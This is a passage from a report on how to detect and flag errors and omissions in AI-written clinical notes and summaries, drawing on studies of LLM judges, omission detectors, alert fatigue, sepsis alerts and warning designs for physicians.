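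The physicians in the pilot usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit, from memory. Anyone who had forgotten a detail would not have noticed that the draft left it out, so the 18% figure may be too low. It may also overstate the risk, because an omission was anything the physician would have included when writing the note unaided, and nearly half of the omissions received a severity of only 1.

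The number of errors an audit finds depends heavily on the standard for counting them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had three commercial scribes write 565 notes and used two LLMs to confirm or reject suspected errors. They found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the Davis figure, but omissions made up 23.1% of confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. When they gave the LLMs a lenient instruction instead of a strict one on a sample of the notes, the share of suspected errors that counted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A buyer therefore can't compare two products' omission rates unless the same reviewers applied the same standard to both.

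O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are especially hard for clinicians to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. This is plausible, but in Biro's test of drafted patient messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The test included only four erroneous drafts, too few to settle the question.

### Why AI judges miss omissions

The obvious automated check is an LLM judge, which compares the finished note with the transcript and reports any problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such judges can detect omissions. The study used 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a removed fact in 298 copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

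The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, varying whether it had to check for completeness as well as accuracy, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Each judge assessed the two notes in a pair separately, so guessing would rank the flawed note lower half the time. Counting ties as half, the judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

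A deployed judge is given one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. In that test, the yes-or-no judges that checked for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, hardly better than chance.

Fox and colleagues say the judge failed because an omission leaves no sentence to compare with the transcript. The judge can make that comparison when a note invents a penicillin allergy, but not when the note leaves out a real one. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and having a program optimize the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

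Detection improved when the researchers replaced the question "is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions:

1. An LLM lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per visit, without seeing the note.
2. Another LLM call removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how serious it would be to leave each fact out.
3. An LLM checks whether each remaining fact is in the note.
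4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A cheaper version puts the same procedure into a single prompt and gives the model room to reason before it answers.

| | Four-step program | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions that it catches | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
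| Content of the flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches more, but a clinician who sees only a low score has to reread the whole note to find out why. The four-step program can display "apixaban, started on day 3, is not in this summary", which the clinician can check in seconds.

In place of the program's last step, Fox and colleagues also tried averaging the individual results into a completeness score. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. At the same false alarm rate, a threshold on that score caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. A product that reports only "93% complete" would leave out the results for individual facts, which are its most useful information.

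Both methods did poorly when the main statement of a fact was missing but the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the program flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Someone who reads the whole note may still find the fact, but someone who looks only at the medication list won't.

The program did worse on real notes. When Fox and colleagues ran it on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those without one. If 15.4% of notes contain an omission, the PPV falls from about 62% at the original rates to about 30%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the strict standard had excluded. Fox and colleagues designed the program and sell evaluation software, and no outside clinician has confirmed that a note should contain the facts they removed. A team would need to set the program's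 threshold using its own notes.

### Learning from past summaries what to include

A hospital record is much longer than the transcript of one visit, and most of it doesn't belong in a summary. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM score every sentence of a record for importance and for whether the summary already covered it. They then set thresholds meant to display at least 85% of omissions, on average. For one set of long hospital records, this meant displaying 236 of 359 sentences, so a clinician would still have to read about two-thirds of the record.

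OmitEHR, a method from 2026, produces a shorter list by learning what clinicians usually include. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used 5,000 hospital admissions, each with its notes and a clinician's summary of the hospital course. The summaries came from before LLMs were in wide use. The method has a training stage and a checking stage:

1. For training, an LLM compares each sentence in the notes with the clinician's summary and labels it as stated there, indirectly related or absent. Of 2.9 million sentences, 5.9% were stated and 30.5% were indirectly related.
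2. A small model learns to predict from a sentence and its context whether a clinician's summary would reflect it.
3. For a new admission, the trained model scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the 100 with the highest scores.
4. An LLM checks whether the AI's summary covers each of the 100.
5. The product lists the sentences that the summary doesn't cover, with the highest-scoring first.

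If past summaries usually mentioned new anticoagulants, the sentence "started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation" should score highly. The LLM would find nothing about it in the draft, so the sentence would go on the list.

Checking one summary took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth of the cost of having an LLM score every sentence. The cost of this method's LLM check doesn't grow much with the length of the record, because the check always covers 100 sentences.

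Two clinicians then reviewed each system's top ten items for 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which items came from OmitEHR and which came from a pipeline that used an LLM to judge importance. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of OmitEHR's ten items per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.32 of the other pipeline's. Both clinicians confirmed 2.84 of OmitEHR's items and 0.68 of the other pipeline's. The clinicians disagreed about 70 of OmitEHR's 250 items, so what counts as a meaningful omission is partly a matter of judgment.

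The review doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, since nobody read the full records to count them. Each item came with an LLM-written explanation of its context, which may have made it seem more important. The reviewers saw no deliberately unimportant items, so we don't know how readily they said yes. These weaknesses affected both pipelines, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the 5.64 figure.

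It is less clear that the trained model judges importance better than an LLM. When Lin and colleagues scored both against LLM labels like those the model had learned from, the model ranked sentences slightly better than the LLM (AUROC 0.828 vs. 0.806). On 300 sentences that clinicians labeled, the LLM scored higher (0.857 vs. 0.820), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The cost of reading the list

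A list headed "in the record, not in the summary" gives the clinician something specific to check, but she has to read each item and decide whether it belongs in the summary. The table shows what she would get from OmitEHR lists of different lengths, assuming she spends 20 seconds on each item.

| Items shown | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
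| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

A physician who discharges three patients a day would spend ten minutes a day checking lists of ten items, twice the five minutes assumed earlier for checking citations. Lists of five would take all five minutes, leaving no time to check other flags.

Showing clinicians the missing items doesn't guarantee that they will use them. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians complete 75 reviews, about half of them with likely omissions marked in the record. With the marks, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software had marked rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But that 79.0% includes every omission the software displayed, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose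 only to 60.3%, an increase that could be chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the marks.

Lin and colleagues suggest sending the missing items back to the LLM so that it can revise the summary. This would save the clinician from reading a separate list. But both reviewers rejected 44% of OmitEHR's items, mostly as unimportant, so adding every item would lengthen the summary and make the apixaban harder to notice. A team could add only the most serious items automatically and mark the new sentences for the clinician to confirm.

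### Gaps in past summaries and records

A model trained on past summaries also learns what clinicians habitually leave out. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes for the same patients, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same items. The researchers concluded that the items were probably unimportant. That may be right, but physicians can also agree because they share a bad habit. OmitEHR would give a low score to anything clinicians routinely neglect.

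Such habits could affect some patients more than others. One summary in the San Diego study left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe mood condition linked to the menstrual cycle, although her doctors had changed her medication for it. The physician who noticed the omission asked whether the LLM was biased against women's symptoms. If past summaries also left out such symptoms, a model trained on them would be unlikely to detect the omission.

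A short list of items that the product always checks would reduce this risk. The list might include allergies, new or stopped drugs, pending test results and planned follow-up. For drugs, a program can compare the orders at admission and discharge, then look for each change in the summary. This check would find the missing apixaban even if every past summary had left out anticoagulants.

None of these methods can find information that never reached the record. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that documented 100 simulated medication histories, in which details such as a drug's strength were often visible on the packaging but not spoken aloud. The scribe left out 10 of 2,160 details when it had video and 358 when it had only audio. Checking the audio-only notes against the transcript would have missed most of these omissions, because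 the details were missing from the transcript too.

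## Deciding how many flags to show

Citation checks and omission lists can easily produce more flags than a clinician has time to read, so a team has to decide which ones to leave out. Hospitals have had a similar problem for more than 20 years. Their record systems display an alert when a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, and a reminder when someone is due for a vaccine or a test. Clinicians usually override these messages, meaning they dismiss them without following them. Override logs are some of the best evidence on how people respond to large numbers of warnings.

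### Two explanations of alert fatigue

One explanation of alert fatigue is that clinicians are overloaded, receiving so many messages that they lack the time to sort the useful ones from the rest. Another is that they become desensitized to a message that keeps recurring. Overloaded clinicians need fewer useless alerts, while desensitized ones might respond if an alert's appearance changed.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

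The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Seeing more patients made no clear difference. To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders, expecting acceptance to start high and then fall. Only the flu vaccine reminder followed that pattern, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

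A 30% drop in the acceptance rate with each additional reminder is steep enough that adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, her acceptance rate would fall to 14% and she would accept 0.56. With five, she would accept 0.49. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit.

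This arithmetic holds only if extra reminders cause the drop. The study could not establish that because it compared different clinicians, not the same clinician on different visits. A clinician who ignores a reminder may get it again next time, so a low acceptance rate could produce more reminders. The study also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer, perhaps because their patients differed in ways the researchers had not measured.

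The evidence from six reminders also doesn't rule out desensitization. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 2.7 million medication alerts to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital. The override rate began to rise more steeply after a year, and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. Both mechanisms probably operate, and showing fewer, more accurate flags should help with either.

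### Why an override is not always a mistake

Override rates vary widely. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors in one hospital's emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts, which is low for a hospital. Clinicians often override drug-allergy alerts at higher rates. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports rates of around 90% in some systems. The highest recent figure is from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), which reports that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

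Many of those overrides were probably correct. Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned a related one. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Some recorded allergies are not allergies. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) explained that opioids cause itching, which someone long ago entered as an allergy, so the alert now appears with every opioid order.

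Still, the Alabama prescribers do not seem to have weighed each case. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record that the patient had, and 98.5% when the allergy involved a life-threatening reaction. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss them. Someone who dismisses every alert will usually be right, but will also miss the rare one that matters.

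Somebody has to review the cases to tell good overrides from bad ones. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gathered 23 studies, and in most of them the reviewers were pharmacists or other clinicians. Reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate. For alerts about kidney function, the kind that might have caught the levofloxacin dose, they judged 12% of overrides appropriate in one study and 87.5% in another. All five studies that looked for harm from inappropriate overrides found more adverse drug events.

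Ignoring allergy alerts is unsafe in some hospitals. At two Saudi hospitals, reviewers found that allergy alerts were the type clinicians most often overrode inappropriately (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). A team therefore needs to review a sample of its own users' overrides before it removes a whole category of alerts.

The override rate is a poor target for flags. A reader who opens a flag, checks the source and keeps a correct claim has used the flag properly, but this might be logged as an override. The rate can also fall without any change in behavior. At one children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists accept 7 of every 100 alerts, removing 50 that they always override would produce the same drop, because the same 7 would be 14% of the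 remaining 50.

### Alert load and PPV in a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US vendor of medical record software, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

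The model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model missed 1,709 (67%) and caught 843, for a positive predictive value of 12%. Clinicians who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

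Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could add less than the full count suggests. The model alerted on about 38 patients for each of those 183.

Clinicians' workload is even heavier if they reassess a patient every time the score crosses the threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would then need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis arising in the next four hours. Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives. A higher threshold would have produced fewer, but it would also have missed even more of the cases.

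Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems.

| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | Version 2, four health systems, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% |
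| PPV per hospital stay | 12% | 13–26% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the second chose a threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases. When the researchers ran both versions on the same patients at that sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14%, so the new version roughly doubled it. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of cases, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught to 42%.

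Version 2 is clearly better, but clinicians would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis arising within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used version 1.

The PPV also depends on what counts as one alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The PPV was 14.5% when each stay was counted once (about six false alerts per true one), but 4% when predictions were assessed hour by hour (24 false alerts per true one). The hourly figure is closer to what a clinician on the ward experiences, so a team should calculate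 PPV per flag displayed, not per answer or per patient.

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires. This reduces the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts silenced later true ones. A product that hid a flag because the reader had just dismissed another would run the same risk.

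### When a flag is worth showing

A low PPV does not by itself make a warning useless. One true alert in eight may be worth the trouble if it saves a life, while a flag on a wrong publication year may not be worth opening even if it is always right. A simple rule takes both the probability and the stakes into account. Show a flag when

p × g × H > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, and g is the chance that the reader catches the error with a flag minus the chance without one. H is the harm avoided by catching the error, and c is the effort of checking. H and c need the same unit, such as minutes of clinician time. In that case, H is the number of minutes the team would be willing to spend to prevent the error.

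Suppose a verifier flags the levofloxacin threshold, and about half of its flags are correct. Suppose also that readers catch 30% of such errors unaided and 70% with a flag, so g, the increase in the chance of catching an error, is 0.4. If checking the flag takes two minutes, it is worth showing when H, the value of catching the error in minutes of a physician's time, is more than 2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 10 minutes. Preventing an overdose is worth far more than that, but correcting a publication year is worth less.

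Rearranging the rule gives the lowest error chance that justifies a flag, c ÷ (g × H). If a dosing error is worth 300 minutes, that threshold is 2 ÷ (0.4 × 300), or about 1.7%. Showing the source passage beside the claim might cut the check from two minutes to half a minute, which would lower the threshold to about 0.4% and so justify more flags.

Teams tend to estimate p and forget g. The first sepsis model estimated p for every patient, but in 660 of the 843 cases it caught, the patient received antibiotics in time, so the alert could add little. Some alerts seem to have a g of nearly zero. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that prescribing did not change significantly when a hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month. In the study's survey, 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

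The time spent on the check can be only part of c. A reader may also believe a false flag and change a correct claim, and frequent interruptions are tiring in themselves. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more workload and emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate.

### Ranking flags under a fixed budget

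If more outputs pass the rule than a clinician has time to check, the team should rank them by p × g × H ÷ c, the expected benefit per minute of checking, and show flags from the top of the list until the available time is filled. The table uses invented values for a clinician who has five minutes. H and c are in minutes.

| Possible error | p | g | H | c | p × g × H | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
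| New drug missing from a discharge summary | 0.30 | 0.6 | 200 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Dose for a patient with weak kidneys | 0.20 | 0.5 | 300 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Treatment advice citing a long guideline | 0.40 | 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 40 | 13.3 |
| Unmentioned drug interaction | 0.05 | 0.5 | 300 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Wrong publication year | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.4 |

All five pass the rule, but the first three use up the five minutes, with a total expected benefit of 106. A product that ranked by error chance alone would show the publication year first, then the treatment advice and the missing drug. Checking those three would take four and a half minutes, leave too little time to check the dose, and have a total expected benefit of about 77.

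Ranking checks by benefit per minute works best when each check is short compared with the total time available. If one check takes up most of the remaining time, a different combination of checks may do slightly better, but the chances of error are so uncertain that the difference is seldom worth pursuing.

The team can't rank a month's outputs before they arrive, so it needs a cutoff for deciding which to flag. It can rank a past month's outputs by benefit per minute of checking, note the value at which the checking time ran out, and flag new outputs that exceed it. In the table, that cutoff is about 13. When time is this scarce, a minute of checking has to bring about 13 minutes' worth of benefit, compared with slightly more than one under the basic rule.

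### When each extra flag weakens the others

The ranking treats g as fixed, but the hospital evidence suggests that readers respond less to each warning when they see more of them. An example shows how this limits the number of flags. An answer contains five claims, with error chances of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A reader heeds a single flag 90% of the time, and each added flag multiplies that rate by 0.9. The tool flags the claims most likely to be wrong first.

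| Flags shown | Chance that the reader heeds each flag | Expected errors among flagged claims | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.35 | 0.80 |

Showing three flags catches the most errors. A fourth would add about 0.07 catches (0.1 × 0.66), but it would reduce the catches from the first three by a tenth, or about 0.09. Showing all five would catch fewer errors than showing two.

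In general, if each added flag multiplies the rate by r, the next flag is worth adding when

its error chance > (1 − r) ÷ r × the sum of the error chances already flagged

Whether to flag a claim depends on the other claims in the answer. With r = 0.9, the next claim's error chance must be more than one ninth of the sum of the error chances of the claims already flagged. After three flags, the threshold is 0.13, so the claim with an error chance of 0.1 should not be flagged. If the only other doubtful claim in the answer had an error chance of 0.6, the threshold would be 0.07 and the same claim should be flagged.

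The example makes several assumptions:

- The error chances are accurate.
- All errors are equally harmful, and all checks take the same time.
- A reader who heeds a flag on a wrong claim always catches the error.
- The response depends only on the number of flags, and not on how often past flags were right.
- Nobody catches an error without heeding a flag.

The last assumption is false but makes little difference. If readers also caught a fixed share of all the errors they would otherwise miss, every total would rise and three flags would still be best. The conclusion could change if readers became less careful with unflagged claims, as Health Education England warns they may.

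How much flags weaken one another matters more. If each added flag multiplied the response by 0.7, the same drop as in the New York reminders, two flags would be best, while a factor of 0.95 would make four best. No study has measured this factor for flags on AI answers, so a team would have to estimate it by randomly varying the number of flags its users see.

### Pricing harm and rare, grave errors

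A team can rank flags using only the relative values of preventing different errors, without deciding how many minutes of a clinician's time an overdose is worth. Clinicians could sort possible errors into three grades worth 1, 10 and 100, and the team could then change those values to see whether the same flags stay at the top. The exact values matter only if the top flags change, in which case clinicians should agree on them.

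A claim that is unlikely to be wrong can also rank first if an error in it would do enough harm. Suppose the claim with an error chance of 0.05 in the example is a dose, and an error in it would do 20 times as much harm as an error in any other claim. Three flags are still best, but the dose now gets the flag that went to the claim with an error chance of 0.2.

Some grave errors are so rare that they still fall below the threshold for showing a flag. Imagine 10,000 outputs that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of an error worth 3,000 minutes. With a g of 0.4, the expected benefit of a flag is 0.6 minutes, less than the two minutes needed to check it, so under the rule it isn't shown. About five errors would then go unflagged, which will look indefensible if one of them kills a patient. But flagging all 10,000 outputs would take 333 hours of checking and catch only about two more errors, even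 if readers kept heeding flags that were false 1,999 times in 2,000.

The clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted serious alerts to be more sensitive, even if that meant more false positives. Yet they often named sepsis alerts as unhelpful, and one could not recall ever catching a new case because of one. The Alabama prescribers' response to alerts about life-threatening allergies also shows that clinicians don't always pay attention to an alert just because it concerns something serious.

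For rare and serious errors, it is better to narrow the outputs before anyone sees a flag. A program could compare every dose with the drug label and flag only the mismatches. If it flagged all five errors and 45 correct doses, one flag in ten would be right, and checking all 50 would take 100 minutes.

### Why vendors and hospitals over-warn

The rule assumes that whoever sets the number of flags cares about both the harm from leaving out a warning and the effort of checking the warnings shown. A vendor may be sued over a warning it left out, but clinicians do the checking. For the vendor, c is therefore close to zero, and almost any flag seems worth adding. Vendors of drug alerts have limited hospitals' ability to switch alerts off because they fear being sued.

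Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, argue that too many drug warnings could increase physicians' malpractice risk. One likely reason is that the log would record a physician dismissing the one warning that turned out to be right. In *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, Ridgely and Greenberg propose that experts agree on a list of clinically significant drug interactions, and that users who rely on it receive some legal protection. Both papers offer legal arguments about drug alerts rather than data on lawsuits, and courts may treat AI answers differently.

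Hospitals also over-warn, only partly because of liability. Khan and Schnipper interviewed members of the committees that approve alerts at a Boston hospital. One said the balance leaned toward "over alerting is better than under alerting", and another described a fear that regulators would cite the hospital if a clinician missed something. The committees were reluctant to add alerts but seldom retired old ones, partly because nobody had time to review them. An information systems employee considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

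A team can counter this by giving each type of flag an expiry date and renewing it only if there is evidence that it helps clinicians catch errors. It can also limit the total time clinicians spend checking flags, so that anyone who wants to add a flag has to propose one to remove. Recording the reasons for each decision, including the error rates and harm grades used, might also help a vendor defend its choice not to flag everything, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

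### Why better models make flags harder to get right

PPV falls as errors become rarer, so a model that makes fewer errors needs a better detector. The table shows how much better, assuming 1,310 cited claims a month, a detector that catches 80% of errors, and a team that wants at least 30% of its flags to be right.

| Error prevalence | Errors a month | Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Flags a month |
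|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66 | 9.8% | 175 |
| 1% | 13 | 1.9% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 0.19% | 3 or 4 |

When the model's error rate falls, the detector's false alarm rate on correct claims has to fall by about the same factor. The remaining errors may also be harder to detect, because a larger share of them are likely to be ones the model repeats every time.

A common design flags a fixed share of claims, so more of its flags are false as the model improves. If a product always flags the most doubtful 5% of claims, it flags 50 in every 1,000. Once the model makes only 10 errors per 1,000 claims, at least 40 of those flags are false. With a cutoff based on p × g × H, the number of flags can fall as the model improves, and many answers will then have no flags. This works only if the error chances stay accurate, so the team has to recalibrate them after every model update.

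The effect on g is harder to predict. Readers who seldom find an error may check less on their own, which makes a flag more useful. They may also trust the product so much that they dismiss the flag. Under the rule, a team would show more flags in the first case and fewer in the second, so it also needs to remeasure g whenever the model changes.

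## Designing the flag and what it asks of the reader

Once a team has chosen which outputs to flag, it must decide what the reader will see. The same doubt about a dose can appear as a line at the foot of the page, a red number, a score out of 100 or a window that blocks the order. These designs take different amounts of the reader's time and help with different steps between seeing a warning and acting on it.

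| Design | Work left to the reader | Step it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Deciding what to check, then checking it | None in particular | Identical on right and wrong outputs |
| Colored highlight | Working out why the text is marked | Seeing | Gives no reason |
| Numeric or traffic-light rating | Deciding how low is too low, then finding the error | Attending | Often covers a whole answer |
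| Pop-up | Responding before going on | Seeing | Interrupts on every false alarm |
| Required step, such as recording one's own view first | Thinking before accepting the answer | Judging | Takes time even when the output is right |
| Claim shown beside its source | Comparing two statements | Judging | Misleads if the passage is the wrong one |

The best evidence from clinicians is a single trial of a traffic-light rating. Most of the other experiments tested lay people on car purchases, logic puzzles or trivia.

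### A traffic light for diagnostic advice

In their first trial, Qazi and colleagues found that flawed ChatGPT recommendations lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. In June 2026 they posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested whether warnings could prevent some of that loss. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases. Each case came with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that the physicians could open or ignore. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

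A control group saw the recommendations alone. The other physicians saw two additions:

- a notice giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests
- a rating of that particular recommendation, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

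According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and a program averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy is 80% and the three ratings are 60%, 75% and 90%, the average is 75% and the light is red.

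A green light requires all three models to be completely certain, so most sound recommendations would probably get an orange one. The standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green. These choices help avoid false reassurance, but if the light is nearly always orange when it isn't red, the reader learns little from it on most days.

GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and rated it, so only two of the three ratings come from other models. That probably mattered less in the trial than it would in a clinic, because the researchers had planted the trial's errors. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and it might approve an error that it makes every time. A team copying the design should use only other models to rate the advice.

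If the 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases and came entirely from the three flawed ones, physicians gained about 15 points per flawed case. They would have recovered roughly half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, although the physicians and the ChatGPT model differed between the two trials. The confidence interval is wide enough to include both a trivial gain and a recovery of nearly all 14 points.

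According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points and each correct supporting finding or next step earned at most one, so the score depended heavily on whether the physician named the right disease. The researchers had planned to enroll 50 physicians and reported on 72. The larger enrollment is harmless if the decision had nothing to do with the results, but it would make the finding less certain if the researchers had looked at the results first.

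### Separating the notice from the light

The notice about ChatGPT's accuracy is a general warning that is the same on every recommendation, while the light is a flag that varies with the case. Every physician in the treatment group had access to both, so the trial cannot show which helped. The notice may have made physicians more careful with all the advice, or the red lights may have directed their attention to the cases that needed it. The light's effect may even have depended on the notice, since the accuracy figure in the notice was also the cutoff for red.

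A product team needs to know which explanation is right because the notice is a line of text that takes almost no work to add, while the light requires ratings from three models for every recommendation. If the notice produced the whole gain, the team could drop the light, though the notice might lose its effect with repetition.

The researchers could separate the effects of the notice and the light by using four groups: one with neither, one with only the notice, one with only the light and one with both. With 72 physicians, each group would have 18, so 36 would see the notice and 36 would not, and likewise for the light. The researchers could then estimate each part's effect about as precisely as they estimated the combined effect, if neither part changes how well the other works. To measure such an interaction with the same precision, they would need about four times as many physicians.

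The control group also saw no warning. Most products already display something like "AI can make mistakes", so the trial does not show that the new design would work better than the warnings clinicians see now.

Errors were far more common in the trial than they should be in a clinic. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong. At that rate, the example detector would have a PPV of 89%, compared with about 30% when 5% of recommendations are wrong. A single session of about 75 minutes is also too short to show whether physicians would keep heeding red lights if most were false alarms.

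Physicians in that session also had about 12 minutes per case. A red light on a whole recommendation signals that something may be wrong, but not what. Twelve minutes is enough time to look for the problem, but someone checking a dose between patients may have only one. The registered outcomes were the reasoning score and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis, so it is unknown how much time the extra scrutiny took. A team repeating the trial should record time and report the flawed and sound cases separately, to check whether the lights also make physicians reject good advice.

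It is also unclear whether the number beside the light added anything. The University of California, San Francisco lists a planned trial that will compare ways of showing clinicians probabilities and confidence intervals, including when the AI's output is misleading.

### Highlights and disclaimers with lay users

Experiments with lay users have compared more designs, but their results conflict. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested colored highlights on 120 online workers (*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, 2023). The workers used a search tool built on GPT-3 to choose one SUV from each pair by comparing cargo space with length.

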